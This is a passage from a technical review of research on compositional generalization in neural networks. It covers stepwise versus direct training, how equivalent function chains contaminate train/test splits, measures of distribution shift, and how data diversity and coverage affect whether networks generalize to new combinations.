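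The stepwise networks were more accurate on pairs of points that were not in the training data, especially in graphs where the points lay far apart. To find out why, Khona and colleagues limited the length of the training routes and tested the networks on longer ones. The shorter the training routes, the more writing out the steps helped. The researchers think the network has to join pieces of different training routes and does this more easily one link at a time. If so, the benefit of writing out the steps depends on the data as well as the task, and it will look small when the training set already includes long routes.

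Researchers can also see how the network fails when it writes out its route. Khona and colleagues distinguish missteps, where the network writes a link that doesn't exist, from planning failures, where it ends at the wrong point. Missteps declined first, and planning failures began to decline only around training step 200. The trained networks also tended to produce routes that were shorter than average. The researchers found a likely reason in a simplified one-layer network, which selected each next point largely by how close that point's internal representation was to those of the goal and the current point. A simple procedure based on this rule reached the goal in 99.8% of 500 test cases, compared with 99.6% for the network itself.

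Writing out intermediate steps didn't remove the limit on length. In another experiment, each prompt included sample routes showing which of several small graphs were joined. The network could cross the graphs in orders it had never encountered, but it failed when a route crossed more graphs than it had seen chained together in training.

### When hiding the intermediate results helps

A result in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, September 2026) appears to support the opposite conclusion. Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They trained networks on paths that left out 5% of the transitions, all of which could be inferred from the rest in this way.

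They compared two kinds of training on the same paths of T actions. In next-state training, the network receives the starting state, the first action, the state it led to, the second action and so on, and predicts each new state. In what they call compositional training, it receives only the starting state and the actions, and predicts every state along the way without being shown the earlier ones. The two are the same when T is 1.

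Next-state training fitted the training data perfectly but left accuracy on the withheld transitions at chance. Using a network 17 times larger, larger worlds or longer training didn't help. With the intermediate states hidden, accuracy on the left–right world rose by 98 percentage points from T = 1 to T = 2. Across three kinds of rule (actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and one action that equals two others in sequence), accuracy averaged 96%.

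The transformer had learned all the training transitions by step 1,200 but didn't reach 50% on the withheld ones until about step 16,000, a delay like the one in grokking. Anyone who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have concluded that the method didn't work.

Networks trained with either method failed to learn the rule in periodic worlds, where repeating the same action three, four or five times leads back to the start. Those trained with hidden states stayed at chance for every path length from one to eight, even though the longer paths contained the whole loop. Accuracy also fell when a withheld transition depended on another withheld transition. At T = 2, accuracy was 95% for transitions that followed directly from the training data and 49% for those that needed one more round of inference. Training on paths of four actions raised the 49% to 95%.

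Detkov and Thomson think that visible intermediate states let the network solve each step locally. If it can read the current state, it only needs to look up a known transition, so training doesn't require it to learn that "left" and "right" are related. When the state is hidden, the network has to represent it internally and apply the next action to that representation.

This is consistent with the results on function chains, because the experiments test different things. Ramesh and colleagues train on every component and withhold combinations. Detkov and Thomson withhold parts of the components and test whether the network can infer them from a rule that links the actions. Their compositional training also differs from the direct format, because the network still has to predict the intermediate states missing from its input, and the loss penalizes mistakes. Together, the studies suggest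 that written steps help a network apply components it already has, but can remove the pressure to learn how those components are related.

### Separating computation, supervision and length

The usual comparison between direct and step-by-step training changes several things at once. For a chain of five functions, the step-by-step network writes 30 symbols where the direct network writes six, which gives it more positions at which to compute things in parallel. It can also do more computation in sequence, because it reads each result before computing the next, and it receives more supervision, because the loss covers all five results. Any of these differences could produce the advantage, so researchers have built versions that include only some of them.

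| Training | Rereads intermediate results | Intermediate results in the loss | Extra positions | More computation in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | no | no | no | no |
| Step-by-step | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meaningless filler tokens | no | no | yes | no |
| Hidden intermediate states | no | yes | no | no |
| Looped network trained on the steps | no | yes | yes | yes |

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the intermediate steps with rows of dots to isolate the effect of length. Their task was to decide whether a list contains three items that sum to zero when added digit by digit without carrying. A small transformer solved it perfectly with the dots and failed without them, even after five times as much training. So extra positions can help even if they contain no information.

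Two details limit how far this explains the success of step-by-step training. The network learned to use the dots only when other training examples included a written solution whose parts could all be computed at the same time. It didn't learn to do so from written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Dots also add no sequential computation, so in theory they can't help a transformer of fixed depth combine arbitrarily long lists of permutations, such as chains of bijections. That limit doesn't apply to chains of five, so it would be worth testing whether replacing the 24 intermediate symbols with dots raises accuracy on new chains above that of the direct format. Model size may also matter, since *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that some recent large models benefit from filler without special training.

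The effect of supervision is easiest to isolate in theory. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares two learners of the same unknown rule, which adds one symbol at a time to a string, T times in all. One learner's training examples show every added symbol and the other's show only the last, but both learners are tested only on the last. The number of examples the first learner needs doesn't depend on T. For the second, the number can grow with T at almost any rate up to linear, depending on the kind of rule. But the theorem concerns the best possible learner, so it doesn't explain why the direct transformers failed on data that already determined the answers.

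Experiments can also vary how much detail the written steps include. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) trains some networks on solutions that list only the value of each variable, and others on longer, more detailed solutions. This changes both the length of the solutions and the supervision they provide, so the comparison alone can't separate the effects of the two.

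Looped transformers add sequential computation without adding text by sending their internal activity through the same layers several times before producing an output. The layer argument doesn't apply to them, since every loop can use the same copy of F. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that loops can replace many written steps, so the length of the text needn't reflect how much sequential work the network does. It also notes that ordinary next-token training provides no supervision for the hidden steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) provides that supervision by training the internal positions to match the words of a written solution, which the network never writes out when it answers. If such a network does as well on new chains as one that writes out its steps, the written text wasn't essential.

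Even without these extra conditions, a researcher can check how a step-by-step network reaches its answers by comparing its accuracy when it reads its own intermediate results with its accuracy when it is given the correct ones. Ramesh and colleagues found a large gap between the two after training only on chains of exactly two functions.

Another check is to score the steps and the answer separately. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained identical transformers with and without written steps on facts about 1,000 invented entities. Questions that combined two facts appeared in training for only 90% of the entities. On two-fact questions about the other 10%, the network trained with steps scored 100% and the one trained without them scored 0%. Early in training, however, the step-by-step network often gave the right answer after skipping or contradicting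 the steps, so a correct answer did not prove that it had used them. On a harder task, finding the one entity that meets two conditions, it got 93% of the intermediate results right but only 1% of the answers.

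## Withholding combinations and checking that they are new

A held-out chain is a fair test only if no training chain computes the same end-to-end function. Otherwise, a network that has memorized each training chain as a separate task can get the right answer by reusing one of them, without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues call two chains F and F′ composition equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. An equivalence class is a set of chains that are all equivalent to one another.

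Three of their string functions show how easily this happens. Sort puts letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie. The three functions can come in six orders, but these six chains compute only two different functions:

| Chains | Result | "tokepz" | "tobepz" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort, filter, mode; filter, sort, mode; filter, mode, sort | the most frequent vowel | e | e |
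| sort, mode, filter; mode, sort, filter; mode, filter, sort | the most frequent letter, if it is a vowel | e | nothing |

If an experimenter trains a model on five of these chains and withholds "filter, mode, sort", the withheld chain has a new label but does exactly the same thing as two of the training chains.

The two functions also give the same output on many strings. Pruthi and colleagues use strings of six different letters, so all the letters tie for most frequent and mode returns the alphabetically first. On about 35% of such strings that letter is a vowel, and both functions return it. Another 24% contain no vowels, and both return nothing. A network that used the wrong function would therefore be right on about 58% of strings.

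Padding chains with an identity function produces many exact duplicates. Six distinct bijections and one identity can be ordered in 7! = 5,040 ways. Moving the identity doesn't change what a chain computes, so the chains fall into 720 groups of seven equivalents. If a random 80% of the chains go into training, a test chain has on average 4.8 of its six equivalents there, and the chance that it has none is 1 in 15,625.

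Benchmarks for large models have a similar problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded benchmark questions can raise scores on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks.

### Testing with and without equivalent chains

Pruthi and colleagues compared two sets of six functions. The "uniform" set consists of random bijections on the 26 letters. The "diverse" set contains sort, filter, mode, shift (which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet), concatenate (which joins two strings) and union (which joins them and drops repeated letters). No chain uses a function twice, so each set gives 30 chains of two functions and 720 chains of six.

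They trained three-layer transformers on 100,000 examples, tested them on 10,000, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They first split the chains at random, with 80% for training, and tested each network on new chains of the same length:

| Functions | Identity padding | Direct format | Step-by-step format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijections | no | 0% at every length from two to six | near-perfect |
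| Bijections | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| Diverse | no | substantial, especially for four to six functions | near-perfect |
| Diverse | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |

Twelve-layer networks showed the same pattern without padding. Padding alone takes the direct networks from zero to near-perfect on the bijections, which is striking because it adds no new function for them to learn.

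The researchers then varied the share of test chains that had an equivalent in training. To find the equivalence classes of the diverse functions, they ran all 720 six-function chains on 1,000 strings and linked any two chains that gave the same output on at least 1% of the strings. Chains linked directly or through other chains formed a class, which gave 14 classes. The researchers first put half the chains in training and half in the test, keeping each class entirely in one half. They then raised the share by swapping about half the members of some test classes with members of training classes.

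| Test chains with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct networks | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rises from nearly zero to roughly 80% as sharing increases, and Pruthi and colleagues saw the same trend when they fine-tuned larger pretrained models. But the rise isn't proportional to sharing. If the model got every chain without an equivalent wrong, it got only 20% of the chains with one right at 50% sharing, compared with 78% at full sharing, so one equivalent in training is evidently not enough. The researchers point out that some classes have only four to six members, which leaves few for training, and that many equivalences hold for only some inputs.

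The padded bijections give a clearer picture because their equivalences are all exact. Direct networks needed four or five of a class's seven members in training before they could handle the rest. With a random 80/20 split, about 90% of test chains have at least four equivalent chains in training, which explains the near-perfect scores.

Splitting the diverse functions by class also changes which functions come last in training and in the test, and that alone could lower accuracy. One class consists mostly of chains that end with union or concatenate followed by shift, and another mostly of chains that end with union followed by concatenate. The bijections don't have this problem, since each class is one order of the six functions. Accuracy rose with sharing for the bijections too, so the main result doesn't depend on the flawed comparison.

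### What counts as equivalent

The 1% threshold is very low, and Pruthi and colleagues checked what happens when it is higher. These are the accuracies of direct networks on splits built with each threshold:

| Agreement needed to link two chains | No shared classes | All classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

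With a 95% threshold, an experimenter could report 84% accuracy on supposedly new chains even though many of them give the same output as a training chain on most strings. The two functions in the sort, filter and mode example agree on 58% of strings, so they would count as equivalent at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%.

A low threshold has the opposite fault. It can put two chains that never agree in the same class, because classes form through series of links. "All classes shared" then means only that a test chain is linked to some training chain, perhaps only through other chains. That probably explains part of the gap between 0.70 and 0.91 in the last column. The low threshold is still the safer choice for withholding chains.

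Equivalence can also mislead researchers about step-by-step networks. On the diverse functions, these networks often gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. On the unpadded bijections, the final answer was right exactly as often as the complete output was.

### Measuring module coverage

A chain that computes a new function can still be a poor test if it uses functions in positions where they never appeared in training. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) measured such differences between training and test before the transformer experiments described here. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, they split 239,357 questions into training and test sets that used the basic rules equally often but combined them as differently as possible. They calculated the difference between two frequency distributions p and q as 1 − Σ pᵅq¹⁻ᵅ, with α = 0.5 for single rules and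 0.1 for combinations. The lower α gives more weight to whether a combination occurs in training than to how often it occurs. Their networks did worse as the combinations in the two sets differed more.

Moisio and colleagues say that their results contradict that relationship, since more varied training data helped their transformers. They also note that the measure uses only the inputs or only the outputs, not how one leads to the other. It therefore can't detect when two chains do the same thing.

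For function chains, Pruthi and colleagues use two simpler measures. The position-wise measure compares how often each function i fills each position j in the test and in training, averaged over the k positions:

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ P_test(i at j) · ln[P_test(i at j) / P_train(i at j)]

The pairwise measure, D_pair, applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions, without averaging over positions. Both measures are zero when the training and test distributions match, and infinite if the test contains something that training lacks.

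Suppose each chain uses the functions A, B and C once. Training contains the chains ABC, ACB, BCA and CAB, and the test contains BAC and CBA. In first position, training has A half the time and B and C a quarter each, while the test has B and C half the time each. The sum for this position is ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The other two positions also come to ln 2, so D_pos is 0.69. Every function appears in every position in training, but B never comes directly before A, although it does in both test chains. D_pair is therefore infinite. It is always infinite for withheld chains of only two functions, because the pair is the whole chain, so D_pair is useful only for longer chains.

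To vary the shift, the researchers made training favour half of the functions at each position and the test favour the other half. At full strength, a favoured function had 220 times the weight of the others. Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos rose in both formats, and faster on the diverse functions. Direct networks scored zero on unpadded bijections even without a shift, so the evidence about that format comes mainly from the diverse functions. Among step-by-step networks, those that learn a separate code for each absolute position lost more accuracy than those that use the distance between tokens, especially on the bijections. Changing the neighbouring pairs reduced accuracy less, and on the bijections it had little effect until training lacked some of the tested pairs altogether.

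Favouring some functions also reduced the number of distinct chains sampled, from 360 to 50. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained comparison networks on equally few chains without any shift. The smaller number of chains accounted for only part of the drop in performance on the diverse functions and almost none of it on the bijections.

### Tests at other lengths

Testing a network on shorter or longer chains than it trained on is a separate experiment, though padding can make it look like the same one. Pruthi and colleagues padded every chain to seven positions. A network trained on six-function chains sees one identity in each, while a test chain of three functions has four. If the order is random, D_pos works out as follows:

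| Functions in the test chain | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_pos relative to training on six | 0 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.28 |

This training set also never places two identities next to each other, although they can be adjacent in any shorter chain. A failure at another length may therefore be due to gaps in the training data.

Step-by-step networks, which were near-perfect at the training length, did well only at nearby lengths. On the bijections, direct networks failed at every length except the training length. On the diverse functions, they also did well near the training length, where many chains of different lengths are equivalent. For example, "filter, sort" and "filter, sort, mode" give the same result on any string with at most one vowel, about 68% of the strings in these experiments. Success at a nearby length is therefore weak evidence that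 a direct network has learned to build chains of any length.

### How far equivalence explains earlier results

Pruthi and colleagues apply their findings to the direct-format experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, in which accuracy on chains of bijections was low but not zero. They attribute the nonzero accuracy partly to the inclusion of training chains in the average. This is convincing, because a network that had memorized 500 of the 625 two-bijection chains and guessed on the rest would get 82% of symbols right.

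They also blame identity padding and the mixing of chain lengths. But identity padding can't produce duplicates when each function has its own position, and Ramesh and colleagues drew their training chains at random from the full set, so the mix of lengths was about the same in training and test. Ramesh and colleagues also described their result as a failure to generalize beyond the training chains, so the two studies hardly disagree on bijections.

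The main difficulty for the equivalence explanation is the direct network that learned all 625 permutation–bijection pairs from 250 of them. No two of these pairs compute the same function, as long as the 25 permutations are all different and so are the 25 bijections. A permutation leaves a string like 3 3 3 3 3 3 unchanged, so the output shows what the bijection does to 3. If two pairs agree on every string, they agree on all ten strings of this kind and so have the same bijection. Undoing that bijection then shows that they also have the same permutation.

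Partial agreement between chains can't explain the success either. Two permutations that differ by a single swap give the same result only when the swapped positions hold the same symbol, which happens on 10% of strings. Chains with different bijections will almost never match on a whole string, because two random lookup tables share only about one entry in ten. A network that answered each new pair with its closest training pair would therefore get at best about 10% of strings and 70% of individual symbols right. A 10% overlap is still enough to link two chains under the 1% rule, so an experimenter who applied that rule here would find many "shared" classes and might wrongly attribute the success to them.

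Results also depended on the network's architecture. With the same 250 training pairs, LSTMs scored between 22.5% and 69.1%, and transformers needed at least two or three layers to generalize. If duplicates in the data explained the generalization, the LSTMs and shallower transformers should have benefited from them too.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish three mechanisms of generalization in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. To test one of them, they built tasks from random tables, so that a network could generalize only by identifying two pieces of input that lead to the same output in the same contexts and swapping one for the other. Accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts on inputs that a series of such swaps could reach, and stayed at chance on all others. The other two mechanisms are using a property that a function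 has for all inputs and reusing one operation in several places.

A permutation moves symbols regardless of what they are, and a bijection replaces symbols by the same rule at every position, so a network can apply the two in either order. It can handle all 625 pairs of a permutation and a bijection by learning 400 facts: 25 × 10 table entries for the bijections and 25 × 6 movements for the permutations. When both functions are bijections, memorizing every chain takes 625 × 10 = 6,250 entries. Learning the bijections separately takes only 500, but the network then has to compute an intermediate symbol that it isn't given.

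Repeating the experiment with permutations and bijections on strings without repeated symbols would be a good test of whether direct networks need shared equivalence classes, because different permutations of such a string never give the same result. If the networks do need these classes, accuracy on new pairs should be zero.

### Auditing a split

Some of the following checks come from *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which built test sets from shell commands and string functions.

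1. Remove redundant components. From 143 shell commands, Shin and colleagues kept the 119 that behaved consistently on 24 trial inputs, produced at least four different outputs and did not simply return the input. They also dropped string functions that duplicated another or left most inputs unchanged.
2. Remove chains with idle steps. In the string task, they kept a chain only if every function in it changed the final answer.
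3. Run all the chains on the same 1,000 or more inputs, and record how often each test chain matches its closest training chain. With 1,000 inputs, the chance of missing a 1% overlap is about 0.004%. With ten, it is 90%.
4. Withhold whole equivalence classes, using a low threshold. Shin and colleagues use a cheaper method and keep all orderings of the same functions on one side of the split. This would deal with the sort, filter and mode example, but not with chains made of different functions, such as concatenate and union applied to strings with no letters in common.
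5. Look for positions and neighbouring pairs that occur in the test but never in training, then compute D_pos and D_pair.
6. Look for trained pieces inside longer test chains. In the shell task, 83–99% of the test chains with three to six commands contained a two-command training chain as an unbroken part. Such a test is still valid, but it may show only that the network can extend a combination it already knows.
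7. Report accuracy on the test chains alone, counting only fully correct outputs. Give separate figures for each length, and for chains with and without identity padding.
8. Compare that accuracy with the match rates from step 3. If a new chain agrees with a training chain on 58% of inputs, a score of 58% is no evidence of composition, and if it agrees on all of them, neither is a perfect score.

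## Choosing how many and which combinations to train on

After setting aside the test chains, the experimenter has to decide how many of the remaining combinations to train on, and which. Researchers often report that "diverse" training data help, but they use the word for at least four quantities:

- the number of examples, such as 5,000 images or 100,000 sequences
- the number of compositions, such as 50 different chains
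- the spread of each component over contexts, meaning how many positions it fills and how many partners it has
- the number of structural types, meaning how many kinds of part can fill the same role, such as the kinds of phrase that can be the subject of a sentence.

A dataset can score high on one of these and low on the others. For example, Ramesh and colleagues' base set has 100,000 sequences but only 21 chains, and each function appears only in chains where all the other functions are identities.

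### How many chains

The base set contains every component, but Ramesh and colleagues found that a transformer trained on it did not learn to compose, even in the step-by-step format. The network did poorly on chains of four or five functions. A likely reason is that each training chain changes the string at most once and copies it at every other step, so during training the network never has to change a string it has already changed.

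After training on these 21 plus ten in-order chains, the network could handle nearly all 3,125. With randomly chosen chains alone, it needed between 30 and 100. A random sample of 25 chains already includes all 20 functions about 93% of the time, so missing functions don't explain the difference. But random samples contain few short chains. A sample of 50 has on average 37 chains of four or five functions, two or three chains of two, and usually no single functions. The network trained on such a sample did poorly on short chains, whereas training on the base set alone left it weak on long ones. When every training chain had two functions, the network didn't learn to handle most of the longer chains. For that, it needed training chains of at least three functions.

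Out-of-order chains require more from the training set, because a function that appears only in position one during training can occupy any of five positions in the test. Adding 100 out-of-order chains to the training set led to partial success on the four million possible chains, and accuracy fell as the number of functions or the displacement grew. No training set in this experiment led to full success.

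These counts also depend on the network. The LSTMs that failed in the step-by-step format were trained on only 50 chains, so their failure doesn't show whether LSTMs would succeed with more. Among transformers trained on 50 chains, even a one-layer network could compose. Very deep ones did worse, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training them.

### How many examples

Okawa and colleagues varied the number of images in one training class from 0 to 300 to find out how many examples a component needs. Large blue circles were the only blue objects in training, and about ten of them were enough for the diffusion model to start learning to change colour. Large red triangles were the only triangles, and the model learned to change shape only after their number passed a higher threshold. In both cases, the model needed more images to generate the held-out classes than the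 trained ones.

Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep a harmful concept out of an image generator may not need to remove every example, as long as fewer than the threshold number remain. The colour result suggests that very few could remain, since ten images are only 0.2% of a dataset of 5,000. The threshold also differs between concepts, so a developer would have to measure it for each one.

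Training on more examples of the same combinations may not help a model handle new ones. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Each property had n values, and each value appeared in training with k values of the other. With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80 points below accuracy on trained ones after the number of images was quadrupled.

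However, k = 1 is an extreme case. If every red object is a square and every blue one a circle, a classifier can name the shape from the colour alone, and adding more red squares won't correct this. The experiment shows that extra examples can't make up for missing combinations, but it doesn't show that they are useless when the combinations are adequate.

Increasing k did help. With under 10% of the possible combinations in training, accuracy on the rest was at chance. With 25–75% it reached 60–80%, and above 75% it passed 90% on most datasets. Uselis and colleagues also prove that k = 2 can be enough if the network represents each image as the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. Their networks developed this structure only when training included most of the combinations, so the proof applies only after a network has learned the right representation and gives little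 indication of how much data it needs to learn it.

The number of contexts in which each component appears is a better basis for comparing experiments than the share of all combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 75% of combinations pairs each colour with seven or eight shapes. Ramesh and colleagues needed only 100 of 3,125 chains, about 3%, but in 100 random chains each function appears about 20 times, usually alongside a different set of functions.

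### Combinations that leave the rule open

A network can learn very different things from two training sets with the same number of combinations. In the adversarial variant of the shapes experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained on large red circles (000), large red triangles (100), large blue circles (001) and small blue triangles (111). These classes include every value of every concept, but the small blue triangle differs from each of the other training classes in at least two values. When asked for small red circles (010) and small blue circles (011), the model drew small triangles.

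Two rules fit these four classes equally well. The intended rule is that the object is a triangle if the first digit is 1. The other is that it is a triangle if the first or second digit is 1. The model's mistakes on small circles exactly match the second rule, so they may reflect a reasonable guess from ambiguous data more than a failure to generalize.

Okawa and colleagues then tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new data. They first added large blue triangles (101), using a learning rate as high as in the original training, but the model still drew small triangles in place of small circles. Both rules give the right shape for large blue triangles, so these examples do not rule out the second rule. Adding either class of small circles does rule it out, but training on the new class overwrote what the model had learned, including how to produce the colour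 and shape of large blue triangles.

The second failure is more informative. If the fine-tuning data still included the original classes, adding small red circles gave the model the four classes of the standard experiment plus one more. A new model can learn to compose from those four, so the order in which a model receives the data seems to matter, as well as the data themselves. An experimenter who discovers a bad split would therefore do better to retrain from the beginning.

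Incomplete labels can create the same kind of ambiguity even when the images don't change. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some labels of red triangles. As the share of incomplete labels rose, the model took longer to learn to draw blue triangles, and the colour of its triangles shifted from blue through purple to red. When no triangle had a colour in its label, the model drew red triangles whatever colour the prompt named. Park and colleagues compare this to an image generator that draws a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

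They describe the shift with a simple model in which z₁ is the colour of the output (0 for red, 1 for blue), z₂ is its shape (1 for a triangle) and α is the percentage of incomplete labels. Training moves the output downhill on

L = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

With s = 0.01, the lowest point is at z₁ = 1 when all labels are complete, 0.5 when half are incomplete and 0 when all are incomplete. The shape is correct in all three cases. This matches the overall trend but not the individual runs. With half the labels incomplete, two of five runs produced blue triangles from ordinary prompts within 2,000 training steps. The other three did not, although they could produce them when the prompt contained exaggerated colour values.

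A fact's position in a question can matter as much as which fact it is paired with. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), transformers learned facts from simple questions and then answered questions that link two facts, such as where someone's mother was born. Transformers that did not write out the steps could answer a new two-fact question only if each part had appeared in the same position in other two-fact questions. Those that wrote out the steps did better in some cases, but they never generalized to a person who had not been the starting point of a two-fact question in training.

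### Adding kinds of structure

Moisio and colleagues define type diversity as the number of constructors of a given type, where a constructor is a grammatical rule that builds a phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same constructor, while "a cat on a mat" comes from a different one. Adding relative clauses therefore increases the diversity of noun phrases, but adding new words does not.

The table breaks down their COGS result for phrases like "a cat on a mat" as subjects. Each row includes the additions from the rows above it, and the figures are averages over 12 random seeds.

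| Added to the training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| participial phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
| participial phrases in objects too | 16.8% |
| adjectives | 26.0% |
| relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| plurals | 69.3% |
| seven verb tenses | 73.3% |
| two invented noun-phrase constructions | 92.4% |

The first row controls for size, with 60% more text than the original training set. The gain from putting participial phrases in objects is the most revealing, because the test is about subjects. The second row was not enough, so the network needed more than longer subjects. Moisio and colleagues infer that a network learns to treat noun phrases as interchangeable when it sees several kinds of them in both roles. The middle rows are uncertain because the results for relative clauses had a standard deviation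 of 18 points across seeds, while the final figure's standard deviation was only 2 points.

This result also bears on an objection Geiger and colleagues raised in 2019, that a test of this kind is fair only if training shows every operation with every form of input it will receive. Even the most varied training set breaks that rule, since it never has "a cat on a mat" as a subject, yet the networks usually got the answer right. A test can therefore be fair without following the rule, though following it may guarantee fairness.

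In SCAN, Moisio and colleagues independently varied the number of different verbs, phrases built from verbs, and longer commands built from those phrases, creating 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 training sets of roughly equal size. Accuracy on a new verb, phrase, or command rose with the number of others of the same type in training, and new structures were no harder than new words. Adding variety in the other types sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. With ten extra verbs in training, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase raised accuracy on the test verb from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, the same addition lowered it from 93% to 76%. At a fixed dataset size, each new kind of structure leaves fewer examples of the others.

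The gains were smaller on SLOG, a relative of COGS that focuses on new sentence structures. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly from adding more kinds of noun phrase. Accuracy on one test of nested clauses rose from near zero to about 80%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Some of the improvement came from changes to the notation and to the order of terms in the output, so type diversity doesn't account for all of it.

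The conflict with the divergence measure of Keysers and colleagues is clearest in the SCAN variants, where accuracy rose with the divergence between the combinations in training and test (the compound divergence), with average correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that training and test contain the same combinations equally often, so that the divergence is zero. If unrelated combinations are then added until they make up half of the training set, each combination in the test becomes half as common in training. The divergence rises to 1 − 2^(−0.1), or about 0.07, although training still contains everything the test uses. Keysers and colleagues increased the divergence by making the test less familiar, whereas Moisio and colleagues kept the test the same and broadened the training set. Both changes raise the divergence, so a divergence score alone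 can't show how hard a split is.

### The coverage principle

Chang and colleagues show how to determine, before any training, which new inputs a network could handle by swapping interchangeable pieces. Their simplest task takes three symbols and computes f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are random tables. If f₁ turns both (a, b) and (c, d) into m, the two pairs give the same final answer whatever the third symbol is. A learner that is given only final answers can detect this by comparing the results for (a, b, e) and (c, d, e). If they match, and training also contains (a, b, g), the learner can use that answer for (c, d, g).

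Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if both appear in at least k of the same contexts in the training data and give the same answer in all the contexts they share. The k-coverage of a training set is the set of all inputs that can be reached from a training example by repeatedly swapping a fragment for an equivalent one. According to the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on these swaps can't be expected to answer correctly on inputs outside the k-coverage. Functional equivalence relates pieces of an input, whereas the composition equivalence of Pruthi and colleagues relates whole chains of functions.

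Two pairs giving the same answer in one shared context is weak evidence that they are interchangeable. With 50 symbols, two random pairs have the same intermediate result, and so are interchangeable, 1 time in 50. Two pairs with different intermediate results also give the same answer in any one context 1 time in 50. After one match, the pairs are about as likely to be interchangeable as to agree by coincidence. After matches in two contexts, the probability that they are interchangeable is about 98%.

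The experiments fit this calculation. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples put every test input with familiar components inside the coverage for k = 1, but the network still didn't get them right. In a network trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose early on inputs with many shared contexts and much later on those with few. Success on the whole test set came suddenly at around 20,000 training examples, about a third of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar components.

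Chang and colleagues also prove how the requirement grows. For n symbols, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that needs k shared contexts requires about n^c examples, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The number of training examples needed grows as a power of the number of symbols. In theory, the exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it stays below 2.5 for every k. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplied the examples needed by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs rose eightfold. The exponent stayed about the same in networks with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For a task with three steps it was 2.58, and writing out the intermediate results lowered it to 1.76.

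More data didn't solve every task. In one variant, x₂ affects the answer twice, once through f₁ and once directly through f₂. Pairs with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂, so the training data gives much less evidence about which pairs belong together. Even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations in training, the network failed within the normal training time. After 36,000 passes through the data it reached 96%, but it did so by storing a separate version of the intermediate result for each value of x₂. Writing out the steps helped but didn't remove the problem.

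### Support conditions and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. The paper was originally titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the added "can" reflects their finding that the effect depends on certain conditions.

Each module in the main task is a matrix, or grid of numbers. A task combines up to K of M modules by multiplying each by a strength between 0.5 and 1 and adding the results. The sum provides the weights of a small network that turns inputs into outputs. A second, ordinary feedforward network has to predict the output from the input and a description of the task. The number of tasks grows roughly as M^K, so memorizing them all soon becomes impossible.

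Accuracy on held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed rose more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough training tasks, larger networks also did better, even though they had more capacity to memorize. How the task was described made little difference. With 16 modules and three per task, sufficiently large networks explained 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether they received a list of modules, an instruction in words or a few worked examples. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They leave open whether training is guaranteed to find such a network.

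The training tasks must meet two conditions. Compositional support means that every module appears in at least one task. Connected support means that the modules can't be split into groups that never appear together. For example, suppose that modules A and B appear only with each other, as do C and D, and that the task network has two hidden units with identical output weights. Swapping the two units' numbers in both A and B doesn't change the results for A with B, but it does change them for A with C, because A's numbers are now added to different numbers from C before the network processes the sums. Both versions fit the training data, so the data can't determine the right answer for A with C.

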